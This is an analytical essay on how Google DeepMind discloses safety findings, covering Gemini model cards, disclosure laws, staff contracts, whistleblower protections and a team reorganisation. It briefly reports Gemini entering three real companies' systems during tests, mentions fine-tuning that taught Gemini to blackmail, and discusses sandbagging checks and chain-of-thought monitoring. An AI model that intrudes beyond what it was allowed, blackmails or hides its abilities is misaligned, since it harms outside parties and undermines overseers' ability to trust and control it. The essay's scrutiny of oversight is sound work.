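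The cyber results are harder to defend. Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 out of 12 on one test, too high to show that it was well below a dangerous level. Google therefore relied on a second, harder test but didn't publish the score, so readers had to trust Google that the result suggested the model was safe.

Shah's reason was that the team would later have to explain why new scores weren't comparable, but one sentence could explain that. Google could have labelled the test an early version and given a range, such as "fewer than a quarter of the challenges". If even a range was too uncertain to print, readers could reasonably ask how Google could be confident that the model was below the CCL.

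The first score, 11 out of 12, is also imprecise. If the 12 challenges were a random sample of similar ones, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. Google published this score anyway, so imprecision can't have been its only reason for leaving out the other one.

Mowshowitz complained that Google's standard on weapons seemed to shift. A company can make a model appear safe by showing that it does badly on a fixed test or by changing what counts as doing well. For example, it might first ask whether a model gives accurate help with a difficult step and then, once models can do that, ask whether the help is complete enough for an amateur to finish the whole project. The later standard may well be better, but a company that switches just as its model starts to meet the old one should explain why and report the results for both.

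Google has some reasons to revise its standards. One is that, as Flynn and colleagues wrote in September 2025, it had sharpened its definitions of CCLs to identify the threats that most needed strict treatment. Another is that weapons experts learn more about where amateurs get stuck. Shah usually justifies saying little about these tests by saying that the details are hazardous. That is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but it doesn't explain why Google couldn't describe how its standard had changed, since the definition of a threshold wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

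Shah's broader defence is that a safety report records a decision and a paper gives the details. That would be easier to accept if the papers reliably appeared, but ASAT's July 2026 summary still listed none for the harder cyber test or the latest weapons tests. And if the report's purpose is to record why Google released the model, it should include the result that settled the question of cyberattacks.

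### Would outside auditors do better?

Shah told 80,000 Hours that he prefers outside auditors because judging an AI company takes a lot of knowledge and attention to detail. He wants independent evaluators to spend enough time inside the company to gain that knowledge and examine the details, and then publish their findings, probably with some redactions. Wiblin compared this to how central banks supervise commercial banks, with expert staff in constant contact with the banks they oversee. Shah said that was almost exactly the model he wanted.

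An auditor could have settled most of the Gemini 3 Pro dispute. They could have looked at the harder cyber challenges, checked how Google graded them and confirmed that the score was far below the threshold, without making the questions public. They could also have compared the old and new standards for weapons risk. Published scores alone wouldn't have allowed either check.

But bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't replace them if it dislikes their conclusions. Google chooses most of its outside testers and decides what to show them. If it also decides how much of their work to publish, an unfavourable audit could meet the same obstacles as an unfavourable paper. An auditor would need the right to publish at least an overall verdict without Google's approval.

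Shah doubted that proper audits were achievable in the political climate of the time. He suggested scorecards instead, and his favourite was AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman runs. He hoped that companies might one day compete for a good score. According to Shah, Stein-Perlman reads every model card and frontier safety report and pulls out individual sentences to establish what each company did. That work depends on the kind of published detail that Shah thinks few readers need. Auditors would make public reports less important, but until they have real access, outsiders must judge companies mostly by those reports.

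### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google released its next generation in stages. On 30 September 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, 2026) reported that Google was withholding it from the public for the time being. Its first users were people who defend computer systems, according to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026). Such a release is meant to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same help.

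The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in another post titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that the model was open to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Two hours later, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), about its approach to the model's safety and security. The model card has the same date. Google therefore shortened the wait for a model card from 22 days with Gemini 2.5 Pro to none, if the count starts from general release.

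Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The weapons chapter also considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly, which would make a reassuring score unreliable. About 30 pages deal with loss of control, including cheating and overreach. In two of its headings, the report finds that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

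Google's assessment against the CCL takes about eleven pages for manipulation, five for weapons and two for cyberattacks, although the staged release had centred on cyber defence. The shorter sections are not necessarily less candid, since two pages of scores can be more useful than eleven of description, and Google covers its safeguards against cyber misuse elsewhere in the report. Still, the report's length shows that Google no longer treats these documents as short notices of a decision. They now contain much of the detail that Shah thought belonged in papers.

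The report is dated October, so the first users apparently had Argon before the report came out. Users may also have had Gemini 4 Carbon before its report. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the model on 28 October as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, noted that only selected users could try it. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists cards by date, had no card for Carbon between Argon's, from 13 October, and the next one, from 5 November.

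The framework allows for this gap. Google normally assesses a new frontier model against its CCLs before anyone outside the company uses it, but may skip the assessment for a small, private release if a governance body accepts the risk. This is reasonable because a limited release is usually safer than a general one. However, as with "experimental" models, the most capable system can be in use while the public has documents only for a weaker one.

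### Gemini's intrusions into real companies

By September 2026, Google had also confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' computer systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that three companies were affected and called it the first known breakout by Google's AI. Unlike a low score on an artificial test, this involved companies that hadn't agreed to take part, and a harmless explanation of the model's motives would not undo the intrusion.

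The episode is weak evidence about publication review. When a company enters someone else's system, the owner can go to the police or the press, so Google could not have counted on keeping the matter private. An unflattering experiment inside the laboratory involves no such outsider. Google's confirmation shows that it will acknowledge a serious failure once other people are involved, but not how readily it would publish one that only its own staff knew about.

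To judge the disclosure, an outsider would need to know when each intrusion happened, when Google noticed it and when it told the affected company. A delay in noticing an intrusion would suggest poor monitoring. If disclosure came well after discovery, Google could have been investigating, protecting the affected company or hoping to avoid attention.

Google says in version 3.1 of the framework that it learns from incidents and that its processes include reporting them. It doesn't promise to tell the public, and it sets no deadline, so any firm deadline has to come from the law.

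### What the law now requires

Until 2025, Google's decisions about safety reports were almost entirely voluntary. Two sets of rules have since changed that.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. Google signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how a company can comply. Under the code, a company gives the AI Office a detailed report on each model and publishes a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

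California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to Google as a large developer of frontier models.

| Disclosure | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full version to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public |
| Report on a new model | Full version to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public, no later than the model's deployment |
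| Serious incidents | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | To the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days |
| Research papers | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |

In the California report, a company must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Google still decides what to cut, but no reviewer can lawfully stop the whole report or hold it for six months.

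SB 53 also makes it harder for a company to delay a report by calling a release experimental. The law counts a model as deployed when the company makes it available to a third party to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If the law had been in force in March 2025, Google would have had trouble justifying the 22-day wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card. A restricted release to customers who want to defend their systems would probably also count as deployment. Google may still have complied with the law for Argon and Carbon. Its list of cards shows only the latest date for each, so an earlier version of Argon's card may have existed on 30 September, and a company can publish the required information in another document.

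The EU code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while California's definition of catastrophic risk has no separate category for manipulation. Google added manipulation to its framework two months after the code appeared, and the Argon report uses the code's term "loss of control". Version 3.1's rule for when to review the framework also closely follows the code's wording. Google's researchers had already studied manipulation for years, so the law can't be the only reason Google added it, but it probably influenced what Google now reports.

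Neither law clearly required Google to tell the public about Gemini's intrusions. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that greatly increases the danger. Breaking into three companies during a test might not meet that definition. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, but Google would send the report to the AI Office. In both California and the EU, officials could know about an incident long before the public did.

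New York has a newer law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

Complying with these rules does not guarantee safety. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for company safety frameworks that draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that the template was not its own recommendation and that it did not believe following the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

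The duties also don't cover most of the research that Google's safety teams do. A company can meet them with a summary of its tests on a new model. It doesn't have to explain how fine-tuning taught Gemini to blackmail people, release tools for studying Gemma, or publish a comparison in which Claude behaved better. Researchers still need Google's permission to publish or release such work.

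## Staff contracts, the 2026 reorganisation and speaking outside papers

If Google won't publish a safety finding and no law requires it to, the public may learn of it only if someone who knows about it speaks. In November 2026, some of Google DeepMind's British staff were objecting to a contract term that could stop them from speaking about such a finding, even after they had left.

### A lifelong ban on criticism

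The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. It had examined one contract and interviewed two employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind faces protest over contracts that ban criticism for life* (2026). The contract contained a non-disparagement clause, which banned the employee from criticising their employer for the rest of their life.

Staff began checking their contracts after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October over Google's growing military work. She told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from ever criticising Google, and that she had decided to ignore it. Other British employees found similar clauses in theirs. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion, where some compared the company to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. Many had to sign the clause to get the job, Wilkins reports. One employee told the Post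 that people often find out about the harms of AI only from insiders.

A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the restriction to former employees. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new staff to remove the section that extended the ban beyond employment. The company also said employees could raise safety concerns internally. Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", the spokesperson said, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. But on 5 November the older contracts still contained the clause, and staff wanted Google to remove it.

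The executive's assurance helps, but less than a change to the contract would. The A.V. Club describes it as a statement that Google doesn't plan to enforce the clause once people leave, and a later management could change that plan. A signed release would remove that risk. OpenAI sent releases to its former employees in May 2024, after Vox reported that it had tied similar clauses to their shares in the company. If Google doesn't intend to use the clause, it would lose very little by doing the same.

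The change for new staff may also be smaller than it sounds. Radar Digital says Google removed only the section about former employees. If so, new recruits still can't criticise the company in public while they work there. The A.V. Club's article, however, gives the impression that Google is dropping the whole clause.

Google has not disclosed how many people the lifelong ban covers. One contract and two interviews show that the clause exists, but not how common it is. The reports concern only British contracts.

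One employee told the Post that if the clause isn't enforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate people. Google may instead have reused an old contract template without much thought, as companies often do. Whatever its purpose, the clause can discourage people from publishing. Suppose a former employee would gain nothing from publishing a blog post and thinks there is a 2% chance that Google would sue over it. If defending the case would cost £200,000, the expected cost of publishing is £4,000.

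### How the clause differs from other restrictions

The A.V. Club calls the clause a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), but an NDA is a different kind of restriction, and someone could break one without breaking the other.

| Restriction | What it controls | After the employee leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Publication review | Releasing papers, posts, code or model weights from work at Google | There is no more work to submit, but the old work remains Google's |
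| Confidentiality (NDA) | Revealing information that Google keeps private | Usually continues while the information is secret |
| Non-disparagement | Criticising Google, even with public facts | Continues for life in the disputed contracts, though Google says it doesn't apply it |
| Non-compete | Working for a competitor | Continues for a limited period |

A former employee who wrote that Google was irresponsible to release Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card would be criticising the company but not revealing a secret, because the missing card was public knowledge. If the same person wrote that Gemini did brilliantly on an unpublished safety test, they would be revealing a confidential result, even though the statement is praise.

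Removing the non-disparagement clause would therefore let people give their opinion of Google, but would not let them publish its test results. Outsiders would learn more about what former staff think of Google's safety work, but not necessarily much more about Gemini.

Non-compete clauses have caused a separate argument. Google told Business Insider that it uses them "selectively to protect our legitimate interests", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. California doesn't enforce them, but British courts may if their length and scope are reasonable. A researcher in London who leaves because of publication review may therefore have to wait before doing similar work at another laboratory.

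### What whistleblower law protects

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and it makes any contract term void to the extent that the term would prevent a protected disclosure. The protection can continue after a person leaves the job.

To qualify, the worker must disclose information, not just make a general complaint. They must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of the problems listed in the Act. The list includes a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, and a deliberate attempt to conceal any of these. The worker is still protected if a reasonable belief turns out to be wrong.

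Disclosures to an employer are the easiest to protect, and the conditions get stricter as the audience gets wider. A worker who goes to an official regulator must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that regulator's remit. A worker who goes to a journalist must meet several more conditions, including that they aren't acting for personal gain and that the disclosure is reasonable in the circumstances.

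In the United States, legal protection depends more on what an employee reports and in which state. Federal law protects people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, but has no equivalent of Britain's general protection for reporting a danger. California has long protected employees who report suspected violations of the law to the government or a manager. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, added protection for staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

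Under SB 53, these employees can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if Google hasn't broken any law. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report the danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with it, and Google can't use a contract to stop them. This section of the law doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

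### An example: a refused paper about a flaw in Gemini

Suppose a researcher in London finds that a series of innocent-looking questions can get Gemini to write working malware for hospital equipment, and she writes a paper about it. The reviewers refuse the paper because it would help attackers, and three months later the questions still work.

| Whom she tells | In Britain | If she worked in California |
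|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Probably protected, if she explains the danger | Protected if she reasonably suspects a legal violation, or a catastrophic danger that her job covers |
| A regulator | Protected if the danger is within its remit and she reasonably believes the information is substantially true | The same two grounds, for a report to the attorney general or federal authorities |
| A journalist | Possibly protected, under stricter conditions | Not protected by either of the state laws described above |
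| The public, after leaving | The same conditions as for a journalist; general criticism isn't protected | Not protected by either of those laws |

She can give her manager the full details, including the questions that produce the malware, because the information stays inside Google. A warning that patients could be hurt because the flaw still works is much more likely to count as a protected disclosure than a complaint that the reviewers treated her unfairly, which is an ordinary workplace grievance. Putting the warning in writing would help her prove later what Google knew and when.

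If Gemini were leaking people's personal data, she could report it to a regulator, the Information Commissioner. It's less obvious which British regulator is responsible for a chatbot that helps people attack hospitals. The UK AI Security Institute has the expertise, but it tests models rather than regulating companies, so a report to it would probably have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to disclosures to journalists. In California she could tell the attorney general, but she might struggle to show that this one flaw could plausibly injure more than 50 people.

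If she goes to a journalist, her earlier warning to her manager helps, because a previous report to the employer is one of the ways a British worker can qualify for protection when going to the press. She might also qualify if she reasonably feared retaliation. A tribunal would then consider how serious the danger was, whether it was continuing and what Google had done about her warning. Her case for going to a newspaper would be weak if Google had fixed the flaw within a week, and much stronger if it had done nothing for three months. She should leave out the questions themselves, since printing them would endanger the patients she was trying to protect.

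After leaving Google, she might be protected if she said publicly that Gemini could help attack hospitals and that Google had left the flaw unfixed after a warning. She probably wouldn't be protected if she said that Google cares more about launches than about patients, which is an opinion. The old clause forbids that statement, so she would be relying on Google's assurance that it doesn't apply the clause to people who have left. Posting the refused paper would be riskier still, because it contains confidential work that Google probably owns and more detail than the public needs to understand the danger.

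She could also run a new experiment on the public version of Gemini, without using anything from her old job. But she would find it hard to forget which questions had worked, and Google could argue that she was still using confidential knowledge. An outside researcher who found the flaw independently wouldn't have this problem.

In both places the law mostly gives her a remedy after the company has punished her. A British tribunal can award compensation for dismissal, for example, but she has to decide whether to speak without knowing if a tribunal would find her belief reasonable. This uncertainty is a reason to remove the clause even if a court would refuse to enforce it.

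Whistleblower law is designed for serious wrongdoing and danger, so most papers that Google might refuse to publish would not qualify for protection, even when their findings would help outsiders judge a model. For example, DeepMind reportedly stopped an unflattering Gemini comparison, but a lower score isn't a crime, and it would often be hard to argue that it put anyone in danger.

### Staff who have spoken publicly

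Several of Google's researchers publicly criticised the company in 2026, mostly for its military work. In the spring, Google signed a deal allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for classified work. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had worked on consistency training, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal (Fortune, 2026). He later resigned and explained his decision in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026).

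The essay shows that a safety researcher can leave and criticise the company's leaders by name. Turner accuses Hassabis and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, of failing to use their influence. But Turner worked in California and doesn't mention a non-disparagement clause, so the essay is poor evidence about how freely British staff can speak. His complaint was about a contract, and he doesn't describe any paper that Google refused to publish.

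During his campaign inside the company, Turner didn't talk to the media, even off the record. In the essay, he never quotes anyone's private words without permission, and otherwise keeps to his own actions, official communications and public information. He withholds most of a petition because he had told its signers that it wasn't public. Turner says he left out material that would have supported his arguments because of these self-imposed rules, and he warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations.

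An honest person who leaves may therefore tell the public quite a lot about their own judgement but much less about the evidence for it. A paper lets readers check the method and results without trusting the author, so speaking out can draw attention to a problem but doesn't replace publishing the research.

Turner makes one argument about technical safety. He expects any credible safety case for Google's models to rely heavily on monitoring their chain of thought, and cites the passage on this in Google's Frontier Safety Framework. But he argues that a secured military data centre would by default have nobody trained to do the monitoring, and would send nothing back to Google. If so, an important safeguard might be missing in one of the places where a failure would be most dangerous.

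He bases this argument on published documents and an informed guess, labelled as a guess, about how Google supplies the model. He uses no unpublished test results. Google could answer the argument without revealing military secrets, for instance by saying whether it requires such customers to monitor the chain of thought.

Liguori had also criticised Google while she was still an engineer at DeepMind in Britain. She told Bloomberg that management responded to concerns by encouraging staff to trust the leadership, and that "it's all left very broad", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Her contract evidently didn't stop her from speaking, though such contracts may have stopped others who were less willing to take the risk.

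Speaking as a group can reduce that risk. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the Pentagon deal. In a vote limited to Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% supported a bid for union representation, Fortune (2026) reported. Their immediate aim was to stop military use of Google's AI. A recognised union could also negotiate over contract terms, so individual researchers would not have to challenge the clause alone.

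None of these public statements revealed an unpublished safety finding about Gemini, perhaps because there was no finding serious enough to justify the risk. But employees could object to the Pentagon deal without disclosing a secret because it was already in the news, while revealing an unpublished test would require breaking confidentiality. Their willingness to speak about military contracts is therefore weak evidence that they would reveal a suppressed result.

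### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

In August 2026, staff learned that the laboratory's responsibility team would move in early September to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. About three weeks earlier, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) had announced changes to the laboratory's leadership. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal had seen the internal email about the team's move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

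Members of the team, which runs weapons-risk tests and studies chatbots' psychological effects, told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but the company refused. DIGITIMES reports that staff also worried they would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

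Google said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, told staff that its work would not change and that it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind. She also said publishing research externally would remain important and the company would support it, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.com (2026).

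That last assurance is the most relevant to publication, but it doesn't specify who will approve the team's papers, whether global affairs can object to them, or what happens when a finding conflicts with the company's position on a proposed law.

The fear about access is understandable because a team that tests for weapons risks needs early versions of a model, including versions without the usual safeguards, and has to know what is changing in training. If the team gets a new model two weeks before launch instead of two months, it has less time to find a problem and less chance of getting it fixed. It will also have fewer findings to write up, so publications could decline even if reviewers never refuse a paper.

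In 2024, Google gave a similar reason for the opposite move, which brought responsibility researchers closer to the model builders. It said that year's changes, which also moved other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group, would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". Both arrangements have advantages, but Google hasn't publicly explained why it prioritised being close to the model builders in 2024 and being close to other responsibility staff in 2026.

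The question of independence is less one-sided than the staff's complaints suggest. DeepMind's chief executive had put the Gemini roadmap first, so leaving DeepMind could free the team from some of the pressure to launch. But lobbyists in global affairs may be telling legislators that Google's voluntary safeguards are sufficient while the team is finding that they aren't. Someone responsible for both the lobbying and the team would have a reason to delay or soften the finding. The team would avoid both problems if it reported to an independent board and had the right to publish a summary of its conclusions.

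Nobody has publicly documented a case of Google withholding, delaying or changing a finding because of the move. The October report on Gemini 4 Argon still included a chapter on weapons. However, the team could have done much of the testing for that chapter before it moved, and California law required Google to publish a risk assessment anyway.

The team's psychological research will be a better test, because Google has more freedom to keep it private and some of it could damage the company. The A.V. Club reports that parents in North Carolina sued Google in November, alleging that the AI on a school laptop had helped their daughter plan her suicide. A study of how chatbots affect vulnerable users could become evidence in a case like that, and would interest legislators. If the team published such studies regularly before September 2026 and then stopped for longer than a paper normally takes,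 that would be the first real sign that the move had affected what the public gets to read.
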